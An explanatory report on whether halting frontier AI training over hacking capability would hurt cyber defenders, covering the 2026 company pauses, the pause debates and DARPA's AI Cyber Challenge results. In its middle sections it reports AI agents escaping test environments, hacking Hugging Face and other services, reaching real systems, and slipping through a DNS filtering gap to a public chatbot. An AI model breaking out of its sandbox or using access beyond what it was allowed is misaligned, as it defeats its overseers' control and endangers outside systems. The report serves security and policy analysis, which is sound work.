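# What cyber defenders lose when AI training is halted over hacking capability

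## What a halt on training would stop and what it would leave running

A training halt would stop the training of new or stronger AI models. Governments could impose one, or AI companies could agree on one among themselves. Supporters give several reasons for a halt, including the risk of hacking. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, can read a large program, find a flaw nobody had noticed, and write code to exploit it. Criminals could use such a model to attack hospitals, banks and power companies, which run ordinary software. The model could also attack them itself if it acted outside its instructions.

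The people who defend those organisations use the same kind of model to find flaws in their own software and repair them before an attacker finds them. Halting training because models have become too good at hacking would therefore also delay the next improvement in repair tools, and some critics argue that defenders would lose more from this than attackers. Whether they are right depends partly on how software flaws come to cause harm and partly on what the halt stops, since people use "pause" for several different measures.

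### The life of a bug

A vulnerability, or bug for short, is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make the software do something it should not. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

Suppose a company makes a program that clinics use to send X-ray images to one another. In March 2024 a programmer adds a feature that reads the size stated in each image and copies that much data into a fixed-length space in the computer's memory, but forgets to check that the data will fit. An image that states a false size can spill data into the neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses that data carefully can make the clinic's computer run their commands. Anyone who knew of the mistake could use it from the day the clinics install this version, and the clinics are safe for now only because nobody has happened to notice it.

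In May 2026 a security researcher notices the missing check. The bug is now a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The researcher could exploit it, and so could anyone who found it earlier and kept quiet. The researcher usually can't tell whether anyone did.

The researcher reports the bug only to the maker and keeps it secret until a patch is ready or a deadline passes. This is called coordinated disclosure. During this period of secrecy, or embargo, the people who could exploit the bug are the researcher, a few engineers at the company, anyone who has broken into their email, and anyone who found the bug earlier.

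The maker then writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. In this case, the patch adds one check. Writing it might take an hour, but making sure it doesn't break the program for clinics with older scanners takes much longer. In the meantime, all the clinics still run the flawed version.

In July the maker publishes the patch, and for a while the danger goes up, because anyone with the skill to read a patch can now exploit a bug that only a few people could exploit in June. An attacker can compare the old version with the new one, spot the added size check, and work backwards to an exploit. The bug is now an n-day, meaning that the maker has disclosed or patched it, but it stays open wherever users have not installed the fix.

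The exploit works on each machine until the patch is installed there. A large clinic with its own computer department installs the patch that week. A small practice waits until October, when its contractor next visits, and a forgotten machine in a basement never gets it. There are therefore two delays, and either can be long. The fixing lag runs from finding the bug to publishing a patch, and the installation lag runs from publication to installation on users' machines.

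Real bugs do not always follow this order. Brotli is a data compression tool used by Node.js, Bun, Envoy and other popular web software. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers fixed the underlying flaw in their source code in February 2026, before anyone knew that it created a vulnerability, but did not release a new version. The AI company OpenAI later found that an attacker could run their own code on affected systems by sending them malicious data. It told the developers, who released new versions and published a record of the flaw. Until then, most users had no fixed version to install and no reason to update quickly.

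### Why repair and attack begin with the same search

Someone hunting for the X-ray bug first reads the program to find where data comes in from outside and what the code uses without checking. In this case, it doesn't check the image's stated size. They then build an image with a false size, open it in a copy of the program on a private machine, and watch the program crash. It is harder to work out whether the crash gives an outsider control of the computer or is merely a nuisance.

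A thief and a software maker's own engineer both find bugs by reading code, guessing where it will fail and testing the guess. Training that makes a model better at this work makes it more useful to both of them. Once they have found a bug, the engineer writes a report and a patch, while the thief makes the exploit reliable, finds a way to deliver it and hides the traces. Defenders often build exploits as well, to convince a sceptical maker that the bug matters and to check that the patch has closed it.

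OpenAI's tests of its model Astra show how testing a model's ability to attack can also help defenders. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving the model 20 serious, recently disclosed vulnerabilities (n-days) in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measuring how often it could turn them into working attacks. During the exercise Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them as part of an attack. OpenAI began disclosing both to the software's maintainers so that they could be repaired. The success rates call for some caution because they are a developer's own results for a model it was about to release. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had made the general point that more capable models can both strengthen defences and enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale."

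### Four measures that people call a pause

A developer or a government can stop a model's training without stopping its use, and vice versa. During training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over weeks or months on large computing clusters. During use, which engineers call inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model works on whatever its users give it.

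If developers stop training, the models they have already trained keep running. The maker of the X-ray program can keep hunting for bugs with the same tool. The halt affects the maker later, when a better model would have come out.

If a company stops release instead of training, the better model still exists. Outside defenders can't use it, but the company can, including on other people's software. The company can also change its mind and release the model at short notice, which it couldn't do if the model had never been trained. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists pausing internal training and holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as alternative ways to slow down.

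A company may also release a model and restrict access to it. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, which it planned to open first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Giving vetted defenders a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets is called trusted access.

The fourth measure, stopping the use of models already trained, takes tools away from people who rely on them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a White House directive against use by foreign nationals led the AI company Anthropic to disable two models for everyone, which frustrated customers, including cybersecurity firms.

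Only the first of these measures is a training halt. A long enough halt would eventually stop releases too, because companies would run out of finished models. But if the terms of the halt allowed it, a company that finished a model the week before could release it months later, giving defenders one more improvement while training was stopped.

Those terms might include a cyber trigger, a level of hacking capability that halts training once a model reaches it. OpenAI already measures something similar under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. The framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find zero-days of every severity in many important, well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August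 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the level but that its safeguards were good enough for a release. Reaching the level therefore led to a delay and extra protection. A cyber trigger would use the same sort of measurement to halt training, a much heavier consequence, just when the models had also become most useful for repair, because attackers and defenders search for the same flaws.

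### The partial pauses of 2026

The closest the world has come to a training halt is a few short pauses at two companies. They began after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services.

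OpenAI first suspended frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume piece by piece. It also paused some training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reports a two-week pause, over by then, in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces whatever scored well. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, but smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

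On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests, because an outside partner had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, describes what the company stopped in response. Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models, for "several weeks" according to Reuters, and briefly paused its own. It also suspended the riskier simulated tasks it uses to train unreleased models by reinforcement learning. By the end of August, both sets of tests and most of the training had resumed, but some of the risky tasks were still waiting for a manual review.

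While a stop on evaluations lasts, it removes the measurements that a cyber trigger would depend on, but it does not make models weaker or stop them improving. A government that relied on such a trigger would have had less evidence in August 2026 than in June.

OpenAI's second pause went further than its first. On 20 September an agent, a model working through a task on its own, was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during training. It found a gap in the filtering of the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause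 therefore covered use as well as training, but seemingly only the company's own use. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says the pause did not affect ChatGPT or the connection through which other firms' software reaches OpenAI's models. This fits OpenAI's own account of the restart, which refers to resuming "internal inference".

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying this was 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI did not restart the run in which the agent had escaped.

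During those 11 days, OpenAI tested its repaired defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software that the company uses, and the same exercise revealed the exploitable flaw in Brotli. So models that OpenAI had already trained were finding bugs, some of them in widely used software, while the training of better models was halted.

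The pauses of 2026, however, are a limited guide to an international halt. They were voluntary decisions by single companies. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay when it slowed its work on Astra in August. Anthropic described its own measures as one company's decisions to put safety before speed, and distinguished them from pacing across the whole field, which would need governments and industry to coordinate in a way that outsiders can verify. The pauses also had a different purpose. Both companies mainly wanted to keep models in training and testing from reaching outside systems, so they had no reason to stay paused once they had repaired the filters and test environments. No such repair would end a halt over hacking capability itself, which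 could last for years.

During OpenAI's September pause, defenders lost at most 11 days of one company's progress towards its next model and kept the tools already on the market. A halt of several years would also leave those tools in place, but defenders would go without the better models that might have been trained in that time.

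## The argument that a halt disarms defenders more than attackers

Attackers would go without those better models too, if they got their models from the same companies. A halt would hurt defenders more only if attackers had some way around it. Most people who make the argument say attackers do, but few have offered much evidence.

### The four premises

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

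1. The hacking capability that sets off the halt is the same capability that finds and fixes bugs, so a halt cannot stop one and spare the other.
2. A better model would find bugs that present models miss.
3. Defenders would turn those finds into patches, and users would install the patches before attackers could do much damage.
4. The people who obey a halt are mostly on the defenders' side, while attackers keep improving by other means.

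Suppose the X-ray program contains nine serious bugs. Today's best model can find six, and next year's would find all nine. Without a halt, the maker and the attackers both get next year's model. The maker patches all nine bugs, and attackers can exploit them only on machines where clinics have not yet installed the patches. If there is a halt and the attackers evade it, the maker patches only six bugs, while the attackers secretly train a better model and find the other three. They can exploit these at every clinic because no patch exists.

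This result depends on every premise. If a company could train a model to repair software without also making it good at hacking, the maker could have all nine patches during the halt. If next year's model found no more bugs than today's, the maker would lose nothing by waiting. If the clinics never installed the last three patches, attackers could use those bugs with or without a halt. Only premise 4, about who obeys the halt, makes the loss unequal, because if the attackers obeyed it too, neither side's models would find the last three bugs.

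Premise 4 also needs some qualification, because defenders can use many of the "other means" too. For example, both sides could get more out of an existing model by building a better harness, the software that gives the model tools, splits up its work and checks its results. The premise is strongest where attackers do something that law-abiding defenders can't, such as training a new model in secret or in a country that has not joined the halt.

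This argument has a weak version and a strong one. The first three premises are enough to support the weak version, that defenders lose something. The strong version, that attackers gain on balance, also needs premise 4 and a comparison of how much each side loses, because defenders could lose some patches and still be better off if the halt set attackers back more. Many criminals may use the same commercial models as everyone else, and a halt would hold those criminals back.

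Hardly anyone disputes that hacking and repair draw on the same capability. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the hacking abilities of general models as "inherently dual-use". The evidence is less settled on who would keep improving during a halt. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, most assessments hold that China either already has models with comparable hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. That would support premise 4 if the United States halted alone, but it shows much less about a halt that China had joined.

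### The replies to the 2023 pause letter

Security professionals were making this argument by spring 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Steve Grobman, chief technology officer of the security company McAfee, told VentureBeat that a pause "will not stop unscrupulous actors from continuing to take the technology in dangerous directions". Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that pretending a pause helps would hurt security teams in the long run.

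A month later, Yiga (2023), in *Halt and Catch Fire*, gathered similar views. John Ayers of the security firm Cyderes thought a pause would give criminals and hostile states an advantage that legitimate businesses could not safely give them. Roger Thornton of Ballistic Ventures, an investment firm, predicted that "merciless competitors and nefarious actors" would carry on and leave the well-meaning behind. Andrew Robinson of 6clicks, which sells software for managing security risks, argued that defenders needed AI to detect phishing emails and malware written by AI, and would probably not be ready if they paused for six months.

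Nearly all of this falls under premise 4. The speakers were worried about fraud, phishing and malware, and said almost nothing about finding and fixing bugs. Robinson's warning also conflates training with use. Under the pause the letter proposed, defenders could still have used GPT-4 and earlier models. VentureBeat's example of AI in defence, Microsoft Security Copilot, ran on GPT-4, so it could have kept working throughout the pause.

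They also offered little evidence that attackers would keep improving. The most concrete evidence in Yiga's article is the leak of LLaMA, a Meta language model, which criminals could then run themselves. The leak shows that attackers could keep using an existing model during a pause, but not that they could build a better one.

Most of these speakers had a commercial interest in the subject. McAfee, Cyderes and 6clicks sell security products or services, Ballistic Ventures invests in security companies, and Forrester sells research and advice. Fear of criminals armed with AI helps these businesses, and security products that contain AI models improve when the models do. The speakers may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond their statements.

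Some of the people Yiga interviewed did not oppose stopping. Barmak Meftah, also of Ballistic Ventures, saw a strong case for the letter but couldn't see how anyone would enforce it. Davi Ottenheimer of the data company Inrupt, citing privacy, called a temporary ban on using ChatGPT, like the one Italy had imposed, "necessary and useful".

The AI companies did not pause, so nobody found out whether the warnings were right. According to Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*, within six months people were calling the episode "the great AI 'pause' that wasn't".

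### Teaching AI to hack in order to defend

The 2023 speakers said little about the link between hacking and repair. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) base their case on that link in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They first argue that a sophisticated break-in used to take so much skilled work that attackers either chose a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to thousands. AI agents can adapt an attack to each of those thousands at almost no extra cost, so whoever runs them can profit even if most of the attacks fail.

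Zhuo and colleagues then explain how each safeguard that AI companies rely on fails. A company can filter hacking material out of the training data, but a model that reasons and writes code well can still work out attacks. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can cheaply train the refusals away. Screening users and checking the model's answers work only while the model runs on the company's own computers.

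They conclude that defenders need AI that can attack. They propose training agents by reinforcement learning in cyber ranges, closed-off replicas of real systems, where scoring is easy because an exploit either works or fails. The strongest attacking agents would stay inside these ranges, under audit. Developers would turn the agents' findings into suggested patches and tests, and use them to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. Those repair agents could then go to defenders everywhere.

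This proposal partly supports premise 1, because the repair agents would learn from an attacking agent, and a cyber trigger could forbid training a stronger one. But the tool defenders received would not be a hacking tool, so repair and attack would be easier to separate in use than the premise suggests. Zhuo and colleagues argue for the plan but have not tested it, and they describe training agents to discover zero-days as "underexplored".

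They criticise reliance on safeguards but do not argue against a training halt, and one of their concessions counts somewhat against the strong claim. They accept that if AI progress stalled, perhaps because of regulation, the worst attacks might never come and existing safeguards might be enough. They think it would be risky to plan on this, partly because present models already strain defences and partly because progress can restart suddenly. Still, a halt that most developers obeyed would be one way to cause such a stall.

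Zhuo and colleagues imagine a criminal who wants money and has the best AI agents available, either through a company's online service or on his own machines. A halt would stop the company's service from getting better models, so only an attacker who could improve a model himself would pull ahead of defenders. They think some could, since attackers may include people who know how to train advanced AI, but they do not estimate how many.

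### The slowdown debate of 2026

In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies began to call for ways to slow AI development, and several of them expected a slowdown to improve security. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for a halt (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

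The letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is only a few sentences long and does not mention cyber defence. The closest it comes is a remark that society may need to buy time to "develop security measures", address new risks and strengthen oversight. The signatories therefore expected extra time to help security. The argument against a halt is that the extra time would hurt defenders, because they would spend it without better models.

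Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sided with the signatories in a podcast interview after his company's agents hacked Hugging Face. He said the industry may have to pace AI development to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

His chief scientist stated the opposing case most clearly. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the need for defences against other AI systems was the "strongest argument" he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In the passage, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Pachocki looked beyond bug hunting and expected to need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He added that this must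 not become "an excuse for recklessness", and elsewhere in the essay he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. He therefore accepted the weak claim, that slowing down hinders defence, but still wanted to slow down.

A Chinese commentary found this incoherent. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us", called Pachocki's point about defence a standard arms-race argument. It argues that if a company says both that it must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first will ever happen. It urges China to keep its own pace, arguing that a country that is behind and slows down will never catch up. This is the attitude that premise 4 predicts, though it comes from one commentary and not from government policy.

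In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei listed cyberattacks among the main risks of AI (Amodei, 2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so.

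Amodei's plan has three steps: evaluators working inside each AI company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. None of these steps is aimed at protecting other people's software. In explaining what the extra time is for, he emphasized alignment most, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. He did take premise 4 seriously in competition between countries. He warned that declining to build AI might leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and he wanted to pace development in a way that kept the American lead.

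The heads of two security companies responded in opposite ways. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) quotes Pankit Desai of Sequretek, who doubted that AI companies would stop and said that "if the US stops then maybe China will go ahead". This repeats the 2023 objection, but about a country rather than criminals. In *Commentaire de Shlomo Kramer (Cato Networks) sur la lettre de Dario Amodei*, Kramer (2026) welcomed a slower pace. He wrote that businesses would still have catching up to do even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because much of their security was designed for human users and human attackers. Both men run companies that sell security products, so a commercial interest in security does not determine which side a speaker takes.

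### Two replies

Critics of the argument point out that defenders start with better access. A software maker has its own source code, the readable form of a program, while an attacker often has only the finished product. Defenders may also get new models first. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises Anthropic for giving its Mythos model to cyber defenders before general release. These advantages might keep defenders ahead for a while even if attackers' models kept improving. But they could also help defenders get more out of each new model, in which case defenders would lose more with every model they went without.

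The other main reply is that slow patching already wastes many bug discoveries, which undermines premise 3. A better model mostly lengthens the queue if a maker already has more bug reports than its engineers can handle, and finding a bug sooner does clinics little good if they take months to install the patch. A halt might then do defenders little harm, and might even give them time to catch up. This reply is weaker for software that makers can update themselves, such as a website, because a fix protects every user as soon as the maker installs it.

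## How AI systems find and patch bugs

How quickly a software maker can fix reported bugs depends partly on how much of the repair AI can do. Some tools, known as cyber reasoning systems, now try to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help, from reading the code to testing the patch. They usually combine AI models with older testing software.

The fullest public record of how AI systems find and patch bugs comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run from 2023 to 2025 by the US military's research agency, DARPA, and its health counterpart, ARPA-H. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, and the organisers had planted bugs in most of them. For *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code of all seven systems and the organisers' records, and questioned the teams. The study isn't independent, because members of the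 winning team and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise the contest, co-wrote it.

### Choosing where to look

The mistake in the X-ray program takes up a line or two of what may be hundreds of thousands. Five of the seven teams began by listing code that might contain bugs. They combined a language model with static analysis tools, which scan code without running it and flag patterns that often cause bugs. They also listed operations that are dangerous when they receive outside data, such as copying a block of data into memory.

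Many suspected bugs on such a list turn out to be harmless, so the teams filtered it. Theori, a security company, used a model to assess each one and used the probabilities behind its answer to measure confidence. Two other teams combined votes from several models and tools. Trail of Bits, another security company, drew up no list and left the choice to the AI agent that would later try to trigger the bug.

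The search is much easier when the system has a starting point. In 32 of the 48 scored tasks, the organisers supplied a recent change to a program, as if a developer had just submitted it, and the system had to check only what the change affected. In the other 16, the bug could be anywhere in the program.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is the main older technique. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. For the X-ray program, it would start with a valid image, change a few bytes, open the result and repeat. It also tracks which parts of the program each input reaches. If an altered image reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps that image and alters it further, so the inputs gradually reach deeper into the code. Engineers usually add checks beforehand that stop the program at the first memory error, because many such errors would otherwise go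 unnoticed.

Fuzzing needs no language model. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has long done it for open-source projects, and the contest used OSS-Fuzz as its foundation. But random changes rarely produce input that fits a strict format. If a program first decompresses a file, changing almost any byte makes the program reject it, and the fuzzer never reaches the code that runs after decompression.

A language model can read a program's decompression code and write a short script that builds a valid compressed file. Six teams used models to create starting inputs like this for their fuzzers. Five also had models write inputs meant to trigger specific suspected bugs. When an input came close but failed, they passed it to the fuzzers to vary further.

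Zhang and colleagues found that the finalists triggered 22 planted bugs that fuzzing alone missed, 15 of them in tasks that supplied a recent code change. The researchers attribute this advantage mainly to the language models, since most teams beat fuzzing alone but only a few had improved their fuzzers in other ways.

Plain fuzzing also caught some bugs that the finalists missed, usually for mundane reasons. One bug crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded a correct answer. Both methods missed other bugs, including two that sat behind encryption or similar scrambling, where the models kept getting the calculations wrong.

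### The confirming input

The system confirms a suspected bug by finding an input that makes the program misbehave. Three teams each split this work between two agents. One looked for an input that made the program reach the suspect line, and the other adjusted that input until the fault occurred there.

Defenders can use a confirming input, as they would an exploit, to convince the maintainer (the person who looks after an open-source project) that the bug is real and to test the patch. The crash record also helps narrow down where the mistake is. Several inputs that trigger the same bug make a better test because they can reveal that a patch blocks only one route to it.

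An attacker can start from the same input and skip the search for a bug. But the contest required only a crash, and turning a crash into control of the computer can take much more work.

Repair and attack are hard to separate because both use the inputs that confirm a bug, as well as the search that finds it. A rule that stopped models from producing those inputs would also remove the best way to test a patch. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, said there was evidence that a system's work in finding a bug might help it write the patch where other code-writing methods struggle.

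Three teams also submitted patches for suspected bugs they could not trigger, as a fallback for bugs that are easy to spot but hard to set off. They limited the number of these patches and delayed submitting them. Theori waited at least 45 minutes, Fuzzing Brain until halfway through the task, and Lacrosse until half an hour before the deadline. These three teams had the lowest patch accuracy in the final, between 23% and 33%, while the other four scored 75% or more. This is only weak evidence that having an input that triggers the bug leads to better patches, because one of the three teams submitted only three patches that counted, and Zhang and colleagues trace the other two teams' low scores to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two tasks.

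### Writing and testing the patch

The system next works out the cause of the crash, which may be far from where the program stopped. In the X-ray program, the copying step damages neighbouring memory, but the program may not crash until it later uses that memory. A patch at the point of the crash would hide the symptom without fixing the copying step.

A model then writes a patch, and the system rebuilds the program and reruns the input that confirmed the bug. Nearly all the teams also ran the project's own tests to check that the program still worked. If any step fails, the model gets a record of the failure and tries again. Shellphish, a university team, also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes to look for another way to trigger the bug.

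A patch can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Outside the contest, Zhang and colleagues tested two patch-writing agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and one the winning team had used, on the 63 planted bugs. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 bugs, but human reviewers found 20 of those patches faulty. The other agent's patches passed for 57 bugs, and the reviewers found 26 of them faulty.

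Some of these patches stopped an infinite loop after a fixed number of iterations without fixing the cause. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. Another removed a step that frees memory, so the program gradually used more and more memory. The projects' tests did not catch any of these problems.

The finalists' complete systems mostly made fewer such errors, but a maker would still need an engineer to read each patch. Attackers don't need to write patches, so if newer models write better ones, a halt would hold back an improvement that mainly helps defenders.

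### The rules of the contest

DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by the new contest's winning team, explains that the earlier systems worked on simplified programs built for an artificial computer design. The new contest used real software written in C and Java, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers wrote most of the planted bugs by hand, basing them on real past bugs, so that models could not just remember the answers.

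Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. The systems had no internet access beyond the approved models and whatever they needed to build their software. They had 12 hours to search a whole program and 6 hours to check a change.

A confirming input earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, because a patch saves a developer more time. Teams could also earn points by judging whether a bug alert from another tool was real, and by linking inputs, patches and alerts that belonged to the same bug. A wrong link lost points. The points for inputs, patches and alert judgements fell steadily over time, to half at the deadline.

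The organisers also penalised inaccuracy. They multiplied a team's points for each task by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions on that task that were accurate. At 90% accuracy a team lost almost nothing, at 50% it lost about 6%, and at 40% about 13%. This allowed for some mistakes but discouraged teams from submitting large numbers of guesses.

### What decided the ranking

The finalists disagreed about whether AI should replace traditional tools or supplement them, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) described before the results came out. The table shows each team's approach beside its results. The numbers of bugs and patches are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and they include both real and planted bugs.

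| Team | Approach | Bugs confirmed | Patches credited | Patch accuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Several independent bug finders and eight patching agents | 43 | 31 | 84% | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Fixed workflow, with models only where older tools fall short | 28 | 19 | 79% | 219.4 |
| Theori | AI agents take each suspect from discovery to patch | 34 | 20 | 32% | 210.7 |
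| Fuzzing Brain | Simple structure with 23 different ways of using models | 28 | 14 | 23% | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 53 components covering the widest range of techniques | 28 | 11 | 100% | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly traditional fuzzing, with models in a supporting role | 41 | 3 | 75% | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Several models working in parallel or as substitutes for one another | 1 | 1 | 33% | 9.6 |

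The scores differed mostly because some systems stopped running. Trail of Bits and Theori competed well early on and then almost stopped scoring. The most likely cause is a Wireshark task that needed about a terabyte of disk space, which can crash a system that manages its disks poorly. Lacrosse's system stopped when the machine that handed out its work ran out of memory. 42-b3yond-6ug confirmed nearly as many bugs as the winner, but it lost most of its patch points because of a fault in how its system submitted patches.

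Team Atlanta wrote that the contest required "extreme engineering reliability" as well as new methods. The team's system failed on every task involving Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, but still won by a wide margin.

Theori finished third because it lost 16 points for inaccurate submissions. Without penalties, it would have had about 227 points to Trail of Bits' 220 and taken second place.

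The failures matter for a halt because engineers could fix most of them without a new model. The laboratory test of the two patching agents supports this, because at least one of them correctly patched nine planted bugs that no system patched in the final. In one case, building Wireshark used up most of the 30 minutes that Team Atlanta's system allowed for each bug, leaving too little time to write the patch.

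So defenders could get noticeably better results from the same models while training was stopped. Attackers could too, and they would have less to build because they wouldn't need the part that patches bugs.

### The results of the final

DARPA's official account, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), says the seven systems together found 54 of the planted bugs and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

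The systems found 86% of the planted bugs and patched 68%, according to DARPA's corrected page. Early press reports, including those of CyberScoop and Cybersecurity Dive, give 77% and 61%. Those figures are based on 70 planted bugs, the number DARPA first announced, but the contest's administrator later determined that there had been 63. The corrected page still mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the bugs that teams had identified, when it is a share of all 63 planted bugs. The systems patched 80% of the 54 bugs they found.

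Even the corrected figures overstate what any single system found, because they count a bug as found if at least one of the seven teams found it. Team Atlanta's system confirmed 43 bugs, including real ones, and Trail of Bits' confirmed 28. A software maker that installed one of these systems should expect results closer to those individual totals.

The systems did much better in the final than in the semifinal a year earlier. In the August 2024 semifinal, according to DARPA (2024), nearly 40 systems together found 22 (37%) of the bugs planted in five projects and patched 15 (25%). They also found one real bug, in the database program SQLite3. The systems did better in C than in Java in the semifinal, but about equally well in both in the final.

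Better AI models probably explain part of the improvement, but the contest can't show how much, because other things also changed between the semifinal and the final. The finalists spent a year and $2 million each on their systems. The bugs were different, and so were the rules for crediting patches. In the semifinal, a team could get credit for a patch only if it had produced its own input confirming the bug. In the final, the organisers tested patches against every team's inputs.

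DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per task. It contrasts this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to outside researchers, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA doesn't say what counts as a task, and $152 is not the cost of fixing a bug.

The spending figures in the study by Zhang and colleagues add up to about $356,000 for all seven teams. That is roughly $8,300 for each planted bug patched, though the teams spent much of the money duplicating one another's work. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000, or roughly $3,300 for each patch that earned credit. This cost per patch may still be cheap compared with expert labour, but it is more than twenty times the headline figure and doesn't include the cost of the engineers who built the system.

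### Real bugs and the people who received the reports

The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 when it announced the results, 12 in Java programs and 6 in C. The teams supplied patches for 11, all of them for Java, according to CyberScoop. Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 real bugs, 12 of them patched, and Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives 27 that engineers could reproduce.

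Helen Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that helped report the bugs. Maintainers already receive many poor-quality reports, so the fund had specialists at the security firm Ada Logics reproduce every bug before anyone contacted a project. In several cases they sent an AI system's patch along with the report.

Some confirmed bugs did not matter to the maintainers who received the reports. Apache POI's maintainers warn users in the documentation to expect errors when the library processes documents, so they did not regard such errors as security bugs. Other projects had fixed the problem before the report arrived. Woeste thinks this is probably because the contest teams had already shared their new fuzzing tests with the projects, and those tests found the same bugs. She concludes that the systems should check a project's rules about what counts as a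 security bug before reporting anything.

DARPA then offered $1.4 million in further prizes to finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the end of this follow-up in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data-storage tool Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000 of the prize money.

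Some teams have published how maintainers responded to their bug reports. FuzzingBrain, the system that came fourth, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects since the contest. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Team Atlanta has found 25 in 16 projects, according to Woeste. Maintainers have fixed nine of those and confirmed another eight. The remaining reports may be wrong, or maintainers may not have reached them yet. Maintainers have accepted most of the two teams' reports, which is better evidence of the systems' value than points scored on planted bugs.

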